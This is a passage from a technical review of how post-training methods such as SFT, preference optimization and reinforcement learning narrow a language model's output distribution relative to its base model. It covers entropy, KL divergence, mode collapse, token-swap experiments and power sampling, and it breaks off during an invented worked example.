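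If the explanation is right, a policy can lose a lot of entropy while its KL stays small. Suppose a base model begins in an assistant's style 1 per cent of the time, and its entropy is then 0.2 nats per token. Otherwise it writes more loosely, at 1 nat per token. Suppose also that a policy always uses the assistant opening and then continues exactly as the base model would. Over 500 tokens, the policy's entropy is about 100 nats and the base model's is about 496, a loss of almost 400 nats. The policy's KL from the base model is only log 100, or 4.6 nats.

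The policy here selects one of the base model's existing modes, so the limit of −log w from the discussion of personas applies. With w at 0.01, that is about 4.6 nats. The other 391 nats of lost entropy are offset by the base model's lower surprisal at the policy's responses. We therefore cannot tell from a fall in branching factor whether a model is 5 nats from its base or 500. To find out, we have to run the base model over the same responses.

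### Most of the loss can come from imitation

Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints from a public training pipeline on story writing and found that most of the narrowing happened during SFT, before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards some responses over others. The branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after SFT, and 2.17 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It was also 2.17 after reinforcement learning against a reward model.

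Entropy is the logarithm of the branching factor, so these figures correspond to 1.40, 0.85 and 0.77 nats per token. SFT, which only trains the model to imitate examples, accounts for 0.54 of the 0.62 nats lost, or about 87 per cent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the contribution of each training stage depends on the recipe and the size of the model. In OLMo 2, an open model family whose intermediate checkpoints are public, SFT reduced the 7B model's branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for SFT. If each percentage is relative to the previous stage, SFT, the imitation stage, accounts for about 71 per cent of the entropy lost in the smaller model and 35 per cent in the larger one.

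An older result for a much smaller model is closer to the first pipeline. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on its own responses to prompts that invite toxic text. The perplexity was 7.10 before post-training, 6.32 after SFT and 6.15 after DPO. The total fall in log perplexity was only 0.14 nats per token, and about four fifths of it came from SFT.

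Zucchet and Linderman attribute the fall in entropy during SFT to the examples, which are less varied than ordinary text (the next section covers other causes of collapse). They also show that some of the base model's entropy doesn't reflect variation in human writing. After long training on next-token prediction, a model's average entropy on its training data equals its loss, so it exceeds the entropy of the data by the amount the model has not learned. This relationship held closely for two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Base models therefore give some probability to continuations that the data would not contain, and part of the entropy that post-training removes may be this excess.

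Not all the lost entropy can be counted as corrected error, though. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduce entropy but make a model worse at predicting the text it is tested on.

### Sampling settings can close the gap

Developers rarely sample from a model's full distribution. They lower the temperature and often add top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. Yang and colleagues tested how much these settings matter on 200 science and mathematics questions:

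| Model | Correct, temperature 1, no truncation | Correct, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Branching factor, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 63.5% | 78.0% | 1.31 |
| Llama 3 70B chat | 75.9% | 78.5% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 37.0% | 54.0% | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 50.5% | 63.0% | 1.31 |

The 12.4-point gap between the 70B models nearly disappeared when both used the second setting. Much of the gain from post-training on these questions apparently came from a lower chance of picking a bad token, which a sampling setting can also provide. Lower randomness can therefore be a means to a correct answer, so it isn't always style in the sense used here.

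The 8B models show the limits of this, because the chat model keeps a 9-point lead even though the two models' branching factors are also nearly the same under the second setting. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), low entropy means that a model's continuations are predictable to the model itself, "not that they are right".

Sampling settings affect the measured KL. A base model at temperature 0.6 diverges from the same model at temperature 1, even though the weights are identical. Comparing a deployed chat model at its usual settings to a base model at temperature 1 would add this divergence to the divergence caused by training. To isolate the effect of training, both models should use temperature 1 and their full distributions.

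### What truncated sampling leaves out

Yang and colleagues made their main measurements at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. They chose this top-p setting partly because base models otherwise tend to lose coherence. Their branching factors therefore exclude the least likely tokens, which make up as much as a tenth of the probability at each position.

That tenth can contain a lot of entropy. Suppose a model gives one token 90 per cent probability and spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over a thousand tokens. The full distribution has an entropy of 1.02 nats and a branching factor of 2.8, but truncation leaves only the first token and a branching factor of 1. Base models probably have heavier tails than chat models, and if so, the truncated figures understate how much entropy post-training removes. Sampling also biases the estimates downward, because 50 responses will miss rare continuations.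 Yang and colleagues advise treating the absolute values as lower bounds and relying more on the ratios between a base model and its own chat version.

The effect of truncation on KL depends on which model is truncated. If only the policy uses top-p at 0.9, each token it keeps becomes at most 1/0.9 times as likely, so its KL from the untruncated policy is at most 0.105 nats per token, or 53 nats over 500 tokens. If the reference is truncated and the policy can produce even one token that the reference has discarded, the KL is infinite. Dropping such tokens keeps the KL finite but omits the places where the two models differ most.

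## Why do trained models become repetitive, and is reward responsible?

Mode collapse is when a trained model answers a request in nearly the same way every time, though its base model would vary its answers. One explanation is that reward training selected the response with the best result and dropped the rest. A response can also become dominant because the base model already favoured it, or because the training examples all looked alike. Researchers have proposed causes of each kind, and the dispute began with a mistake about how one model was trained.

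### The 2022 dispute

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer known as janus reported that the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 varied far less than that of the base model, davinci. Asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no single answer and that everyone had to decide for themselves, with probabilities above 99 per cent on many tokens. When asked for random numbers, it favoured certain ones. OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, using human demonstrations and model-written samples that raters had given full marks. Before this was known, janus had attributed the lack of variety to RLHF, and many readers had accepted that explanation.

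Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, suggested a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning might mostly teach a model to give its temperature-zero answer wherever possible, much as if training had multiplied all the logits (the scores that a network converts into next-token probabilities) by a constant. The repeated answer would then be the one that was already most likely before fine-tuning. Christiano acknowledged that the real effect was slightly more sophisticated.

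If training only multiplied the base model's logits by a constant, sampling at a temperature equal to that constant would undo the change exactly. Janus found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and that at 1.9 the text followed the usual template at first but soon broke down into nonsense. If the constant were above 1.9, the output at 1.9 should still have been more orderly than the base model's. If it were lower, the base model's variety should have returned before the nonsense began. Scaling therefore can't be the whole explanation for this model.

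*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post by researchers at the company Conjecture, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model lacked the earlier model's strong preference for one number. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two trained models. The researchers suggested that RLHF's KL penalty keeps entropy close to the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. As evidence against their view, they noted that in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, the RLHF version was less well calibrated and had lower entropy on test questions.

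One reader objected that the post measured the wrong thing. This reader had found 003's poems much less varied than 002's, and argued that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends at the same wedding party. The objection is sound. The entropy of a policy's responses is the entropy of their outcomes plus the average entropy among responses that share an outcome, so varied wording can keep the total high even when every response has the same outcome.

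The dispute also didn't settle what role reward plays. Although 002 had no reinforcement learning, raters had picked some of its training examples by score, and a model that imitates top-rated samples is still shaped by that selection. It may also copy any repetitiveness in the models that wrote the samples. Knowing whether a developer used RLHF or fine-tuning therefore doesn't establish whether a surviving response was selected for its result.

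### What the reward objective predicts

Korbak and colleagues first consider training with a reward and no penalty. If a single response scores highest, the optimal policy gives that response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible response. The reward applies to one response at a time, so variety across responses does not increase it. If several responses tie for the top score, reward alone does not determine which of them the policy gives.

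When responses earn equal reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps their relative odds from the reference. Suppose the reference gives correct answer A 40 per cent of the time, correct answer B 10 per cent, and wrong answers the other 50 per cent, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. A remains four times as likely as B at every β, and as β approaches zero, the policy gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. A policy that always gave A would earn the same reward, but its KL would be 0.916 nats instead of 0.693. The extra 0.223 nats would be same-outcome divergence.

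The odds stay the same only if the rewards tie exactly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the odds between any two responses at the optimum as

log [ π(A) / π(B) ] = log [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] + (reward of A − reward of B) / β.

With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. With β at 0.04, the same gap multiplies them by 12. A less likely response overtakes a more likely one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the log of their odds under the reference. At β = 0.001, B needs a reward 0.0014 higher to overtake A, and a response that was a million times less likely needs an advantage of only 0.014.

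A response that wins this way was chosen for its score and may have been rare before training. Its higher score may or may not reflect a better result. A learned reward model could easily give two equally good jokes scores that differ by 0.014 for no good reason, and a policy at the optimum would then almost always tell the higher-scoring one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability at the optimum. This is true, but a response 10⁴³ times less likely than the alternative will never appear in practice.

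GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equally rewarded answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, with full reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty produced a model that gave only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. This is more extreme than the optimum for equal rewards would suggest, unless the base model's preference was itself extreme. Any run that settled on 2 contradicts the formula, under which equal rewards can't make the less likely answer become the more likely one.

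The researchers then adjusted the rewards so that all sufficiently good responses would be equally likely at the optimum. Many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format, so the earlier loss of variety had not increased the reward. Ordinary reward training reduced variety less on open-ended chat prompts. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after it, depending on the algorithm, a difference well within the margin of error. The starting model for these prompts had already been through post-training, so it may have lost much of its variety earlier.

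### How training favours whatever is already ahead

If the optimum doesn't explain collapse between tied answers, the route that training takes might. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, trained by small steps that increase average reward. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average. They show that

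rate of change of log [ π(A) / π(B) ] = π(A) × advantage of A − π(B) × advantage of B.

Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability, because the policy learns most from what it already produces. In the example with A and B, the average reward starts at 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The push is 0.2 for A and only 0.05 for B, so A's lead in probability grows even though both answers earn the same reward.

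Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting growth in the odds as exponential. With tied answers it is slower, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks to zero as errors disappear. Solving their equation for this example gives the following odds:

| Share of answers correct | Odds of A to B during training | Odds of A to B at the penalized optimum with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
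| 95% | 14 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 99% | 30 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 93 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Reward drives this process, since without an advantage nothing would be reinforced. But A beats B only because it was more likely at the start, and if the two start out equally likely, chance decides which one wins. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, where a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred restored all four. Chance may also explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on 2. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an earlier forum post, argued along related lines for changing the update so that each action receives only a finite amount of reinforcement.

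A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 4 to 1 only if β is large enough and training lasts long enough. Many RLVR recipes omit the penalty. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

Without some control, entropy in these runs tends to fall early. In one experiment in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a standard algorithm had used up most of its entropy after about 175 steps. The policy then kept sampling the same few paths and learned little more from them. Cui and others proposed a formula in 2025, quoted in *No Free Lunch* (2025), that treats this as a trade:

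performance = −a × exp(entropy) + b,

with a and b fitted to the data. On this account, the policy spends entropy to gain performance and reaches a ceiling of b − a when none is left.

Later work makes it doubtful that lost entropy measures how well training has selected for results, even though the formula might suggest it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. It traced the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens in responses that scored above average, and found that changing these tokens' weight in the update both controlled entropy and improved performance.

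Entropy also depends on settings unrelated to what the reward measures. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) proves that, for a basic algorithm, training on responses sampled at a temperature below 1 lowers entropy relative to ordinary sampling, and a temperature above 1 raises it. Clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, also affects entropy. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token's probability can rise from 80 per cent to 96, but from 1 per cent to only 1.2. Some developers have raised the upper limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which analyses the effect of clipping on entropy, notes that some researchers have improved performance by minimizing entropy directly. Their training favoured responses that were already likely, and many of those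 were correct.

Collapse can also go far enough to harm performance. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group a model's solutions into strategies, meaning sets of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched what a person would recognize as different methods. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, common RLVR algorithms concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a model needs a minimum stock of strategies to stay accurate across varied problems.

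In experiments with two model families and five training recipes, two of which penalized divergence, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly. When the researchers prompted the models for other strategies, the models were increasingly unable to produce them. The researchers' method, which prompts for several strategies during training and balances progress among them, scored up to 13.4 percentage points above strong baselines. Another language model wrote those prompts, so some of the gain may come from its guidance.

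A strategy that takes over in this way produced correct answers, so reward helped it survive. But an optimizer that selected strategies by their results would not eliminate the ones needed to maintain accuracy.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Raters can also give the likeliest response a genuine advantage in reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They model the reward as

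reward = true quality + α × log π₀(y),

where α measures the taste for text that a base model finds likely. To estimate it, they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more typical response also received a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Equal correctness does not guarantee equal quality, since a more typical answer may also be clearer, so part of this effect may be deserved.

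Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the penalized objective gives a policy proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

Among responses of equal quality, this is the power distribution from the discussion of sharpening. An exponent of 2 would turn the 4-to-1 odds between A and B into 16 to 1.

The estimates of α cannot be used directly in that exponent, because they are based on log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The per-token version still has a large effect. Suppose one response is 0.1 nats per token more likely than another of equal quality. With α at 0.57, its reward is 0.057 higher. If ratings and rewards are on the same scale, this difference multiplies its odds by about 4 when β is 0.04, and by about 10²⁴ when β is 0.001.

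Typicality bias makes it hard to separate selection from sharpening. Training favors responses with higher scores, but those responses score higher because they were already likely. The resulting change from the reference looks like the effect of lowering the temperature. The policy has become better at getting a high score from the reward model, but not at writing a funny joke or a good story, because typicality only decided between equally good responses.

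Trained models can still produce the less typical responses. When the researchers asked models for five responses with their probabilities, instead of one, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that models can state the right distribution but fail to sample from it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) finds that models asked to draw a sample collapse to one answer, and that the collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training. This suggests that preference data is not the only cause, because the first of those stages is usually imitation.

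### Collapse through imitation

Researchers disagree about how much imitation contributes to repetitiveness. In some of the pipelines described earlier, most of the entropy loss came from SFT. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in a truthfulness test produced answers that all meant the same thing. Answers to a factual question may agree just because the model has learned the answer.

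The two findings may also concern different kinds of variety, since a model can lose variety in its wording before it loses variety in its answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both kinds after each training stage and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

Zucchet and Linderman found a relation between entropy and training loss which implies that, on average, a model is at least as varied as its examples once SFT has converged. SFT can still make a model repetitive if the examples are repetitive. If every example opens with the same phrase, the model will learn to open with it too. The people who wrote the examples may have had a reason for choosing that phrase, but the model learns it by copying, without any comparison to an alternative during training.

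A small set of examples can narrow a model further. Suppose 100 answers are equally common, and a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a random sample of 20. Two draws from the true distribution agree 1 per cent of the time, while two draws from the model agree about 6 per cent of the time on average. Chance determines which answers remain. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) studied the effect by fitting 10,000 small networks to samples of various sizes from each of its artificial languages. Some conditions produced mode collapse without any reward, and others produced models more varied than the language.

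Distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities, is another cause of repetition. The training can minimize either direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), lets it drop some of the teacher's alternatives with little penalty. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small student on mathematics problems with three teachers of different sizes. In every case, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text had an effect two to three times smaller.

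The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the student cannot match its teacher. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where training with the usual penalty amounts to minimizing the reverse KL to the exact optimum. A network flexible enough to reach that optimum would keep all the variety in it, but one that falls short may lose some, which could be another reason real runs collapse further than the formula predicts. The surviving alternatives would then be those easiest for the network to represent, whether or not they lead to better results.

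Self-distillation can compound the loss of variety. The teacher is the same model with extra information about how to solve the task, which makes its answers less varied. The student copies those answers, and the next teacher is built from the student, so it starts with even less variety. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under the reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the current student, but not when the teacher was a slowly moving average of past students. All these runs used the same kind of extra information, which steers the model towards correct answers, but whether entropy collapsed depended on the direction of the divergence and how quickly the teacher changed.

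## Which of the differences change what the model achieves?

Several research groups have swapped individual tokens between a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, to see which differences matter. A few per cent of the tokens accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, and many of these were ordinary words that a reader would take for style.

### Where reinforcement learning changes a model

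In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained from it by RLVR. One was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The trained models answered problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The team ran the base model over each answer and compared its next-token distribution with the trained model's at every position.

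The trained and base models' next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. The average difference was largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Even where the models clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL.

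SFT changed the model far more than reinforcement learning did. The team trained the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of answers by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and found higher divergence throughout the response. Some of that divergence may reflect DeepSeek-R1's writing style. The team tested the effect of individual tokens only in the models trained by reinforcement learning, so we don't know how much of SFT's wider changes affect accuracy.

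These comparisons use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint between their distributions. It can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, at any position. If a trained model always picks a token that the base model gives 1 per cent probability, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 nats and the KL is 4.6. If that probability is one in a million, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.69, while the KL rises to 13.8. The results therefore show where the models differ, but adding them up does not give the total KL.

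### The swap test

To see whether the divergent positions matter, the team had the two models write a response together:

1. Both models read the problem and the response so far.
2. Software calculates the divergence between their next-token distributions.
3. If the divergence is above a fixed threshold, the trained model supplies the next token. Otherwise the base model does.
4. Software adds the token to the text, and the process repeats until the response ends.

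In the reverse test, the trained model writes the response and the base model supplies the tokens at divergent positions. The researchers also limited the number of swaps and let the main model finish the response alone, which showed how accuracy changed as swaps accumulated. They averaged accuracy over 32 responses per problem.

| Problems and recipe | Trained model's tokens in the base model's text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens in the trained model's text | Accuracy |
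|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% → over 25% | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% | 5.3% → over 14% | 4.7% | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.5% | 5.0% → over 33% | 9.9% | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

The percentages leave out swaps in which both models produced the same token. In the first row, the trained model changed only 38 tokens per response. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was responsible. Taking the trained model's tokens at random positions instead improved accuracy much more slowly.

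Part of this result follows from the design, because swapping tokens at every position where the two models differ rebuilds the trained model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the base model's top token is used unless the trained model's top token is different, and then the trained model's token replaces it. The resulting text is exactly what the trained model would have written by always taking its own top token, so the accuracy had to match. The informative finding is that only 1 to 4 per cent of tokens were replaced. In a control, inserting random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions gave no improvement over the base model.

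The reverse test may overstate how much the tokens matter. On AIME 2025, the trained models did slightly worse when given some of the base model's tokens than the base model did alone. This suggests that mixing itself lowers performance somewhat, perhaps because the trained models have to continue text they would rarely write.

Swapped tokens can also add ability that the base model lacks. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied 8 per cent of the tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, which then recovered most of the larger model's ability. The base model may have been unable to find those tokens on its own. This concern is weaker for the Qwen models in the table, because the trained model's choices were usually among the base model's top three.

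### Decisive tokens can still carry mostly same-outcome divergence

The swap test also lets us estimate how much divergence these tokens contribute. The mixed writer differs from the base model only where the trained model supplies the token. At each of those positions, the KL is at least twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. (The midpoint is the distribution with the lowest average KL from the two models, and using the base model's distribution in its place would give half the KL.)

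For DAPO on AIME 2024, the trained model supplied an average of 410 tokens per response, counting tokens that matched the base model's choice. The threshold was 0.08 nats, so each of these positions contributed at least 0.16 nats of KL. The mixed writer was therefore at least 66 nats from the base model under the experiment's sampling settings.

Only a small part of the 66 nats can be outcome divergence. Raising accuracy from 8.2 to 44.8 per cent takes at least 0.48 nats. The true average over problems is probably higher, because this figure pools them. But even if the base model solved each problem only one time in a million, far less often than it does, the average would be at most about 6 nats. The rest is same-outcome divergence, even though it comes from the tokens that produced the gain.

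Both can be true because the tokens are a means to the right answer, like the written steps in the earlier example. The trained model uses a much narrower set of routes to correct answers than the policy with the least divergence would.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide evidence that some of this narrowing was unnecessary. They tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then combined the two models, using the trained model's top token wherever the models' top tokens differed, which was about 4 per cent of positions. The base model sampled freely everywhere else, so the combination was not guaranteed to match the trained model. It solved 18.4 per cent of problems per attempt, compared with 10.0 per cent for the base model and 19.3 per cent for the trained one. The combination therefore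 achieved about 90 per cent of the trained model's gain (95 per cent interval 77 to 109).

Given 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. The mixture kept most of the trained model's single-attempt accuracy and more of the base model's variety than the trained model did.

### Words that look like style

The tokens that mattered in the swap test are hard to recognize by reading. The Qwen team found that the base model's replacements were mostly sensible, and that many meant the same to a human reader as the words they replaced, but the replacements still led the trained model towards wrong answers. A list of important words would not identify these tokens either. "The" was among the most frequent words at divergent positions, yet the two models agreed closely at nearly all of its other occurrences.

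Zhang and colleagues found that a difference that looks like pure style, the opening of a response, can affect accuracy. Their trained model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model produced almost 16 different openings in 16 responses. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about 35 per cent of the gain from training. Swapping in the trained model's tokens at later positions added another 5.2 percentage points. Using the base model's own top token at those positions instead raised accuracy to only 14.7 per cent, so most of the added gain came from the trained model's choices and not from reduced randomness.

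The trained model wrote "Wait", which looks like a sign of careful reasoning, 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later swaps. The trained model may gain from writing it at the right moment, which a fixed rule would miss, or the word may have little to do with the model's success.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found an even larger effect when they made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 42 to 78 per cent, slightly above the 75 per cent of a version trained by reinforcement learning. Length alone does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long but scored below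 the base model with no fixed opening.

In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from about 0.14 to 0.65, which by itself adds only 0.68 nats of divergence. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the base model performs nearly as well as the fully trained model when a simplified version of the trained model supplies the first 20 tokens.

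The effect of "Okay" comes from the training data. Olmo's developers included worked reasoning examples in a late stage of pretraining, and 83 per cent of the synthetic ones began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the stage. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model trained on the unedited data. When they also used "Okay," as a label for questions in the data, starting with "Okay" reduced accuracy to 0.2 per cent, because the model wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given.

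Whether an opening word is style therefore depends on what the model has learned to write after it, which a reader can't tell from the word alone. A small shift in the probability of a greeting-like word can thus matter more for accuracy than tens of nats of divergence in layout.

### Can sharpening alone raise accuracy?

Since the trained models mostly chose tokens that already had high probability under the base model, sharpening might explain much of their gain. Karan and Du tested this with power sampling, which approximately samples from the power distribution without any training or outside score. Their method generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, favouring text with higher probability under the base model. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. Generating a typical answer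 this way takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model were close to those of reinforcement learning:

| Test | Base model, temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
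| GPQA (science questions) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and lowering the temperature alone recovered 67 per cent. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) later reported results that matched or exceeded reinforcement learning in several settings, using a method more than ten times faster.

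Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation. They argue that these methods do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation and instead search for likely text. To test this, they drew 16 responses at temperature 0.25 and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. This is best-of-n sampling scored by the model's own probabilities, with no answer checker.

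On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter base model scored 39.0 per cent with ordinary sampling, 63.1 at a lower temperature and 67.2 with best-of-16. A variant that kept the four most likely partial responses after every 64 tokens and continued from copies of them scored 70.0. A recent power sampler scored 70.6, so the simpler methods achieved most of its gain over ordinary sampling.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely than existing samplers do. The base model collapsed into very short responses, because every additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. Existing samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the power distribution. On the chat version of the same model, which had presumably learned sensible lengths, the closer match gave the best MATH-500 score of any method, 78.4 per cent compared with 76.9 for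 the power sampler. So sharpening whole responses can help, but only if the model's most likely responses are good.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this condition exact. Let P be the probability of a correct response under a power distribution with exponent α. They prove that

rate of change of P as α grows = P × (1 − P) × (average log-probability of correct responses − average log-probability of incorrect responses).

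The log-probabilities are the base model's, averaged over responses drawn from the power distribution. If P is 30 per cent and correct responses are on average 5 nats more likely than incorrect ones, raising α by 0.1 raises P by about 10 percentage points. If incorrect responses are more likely on average, raising α lowers P. At very large α, success depends only on whether the most likely response is correct. In a trial on 20 problems, the model solved one problem every time at α = 2 but did best on another only at α = 16.

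This may help explain why sharpening did less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on three base models. On MATH-500 it added 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, which left the models well short of those trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME it gave no consistent gain for either model they tested, and for the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Their comparison was stricter than Karan and Du's because their baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of sharpening. The poor results could also reflect the sampler's failure to converge, so they do not show that ideal sharpening would fail.

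Sharpening can therefore improve results without selecting for correctness. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, the power distribution is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the response. An α of 4 corresponds to a β of one third. A policy trained this way could diverge considerably from its reference and solve many more problems, even though its training rewarded only likely text.

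### Apportioning a measured divergence

No published study seems to have divided the total KL between a post-trained language model and its base model into outcome and style. The experiment with 200 possible actions applied the outcome split to a small artificial problem. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) divides the KL by chosen events, but for models trained on formal languages. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) averages the KL separately over supported and unsupported factual claims. The reference model in that study was already a chat model, so the figures leave out whatever its earlier post-training changed.

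The methods for a fuller account exist, and researchers could combine them as follows:

1. Name the outcome before looking at how the policy has changed, and fix the answer checker and the length limit.
2. Measure the total KL per response on the policy's own responses, with both models at temperature 1 and without truncation.
3. Sample both models on each question, calculate the outcome divergence, and average it over the questions.
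4. Repeat the KL measurement with a style prompt for the base model, and check whether the prompt changes the outcome.
5. Sort positions into groups, such as openings, layout and the choice of the next step, and add up the KL in each group. Then let the policy write while the base model supplies the tokens for one group at a time. If the outcomes stay the same, count that group's nats as style.
6. Report the nats that none of these tests explains.

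In an invented example, training raises a model's accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent:

| Measurement | Nats per response |
|---|---|
| Total KL from the base model | 60 |
| Outcome divergence | 1.5 |
| KL from the base model with a style prompt | 30 |
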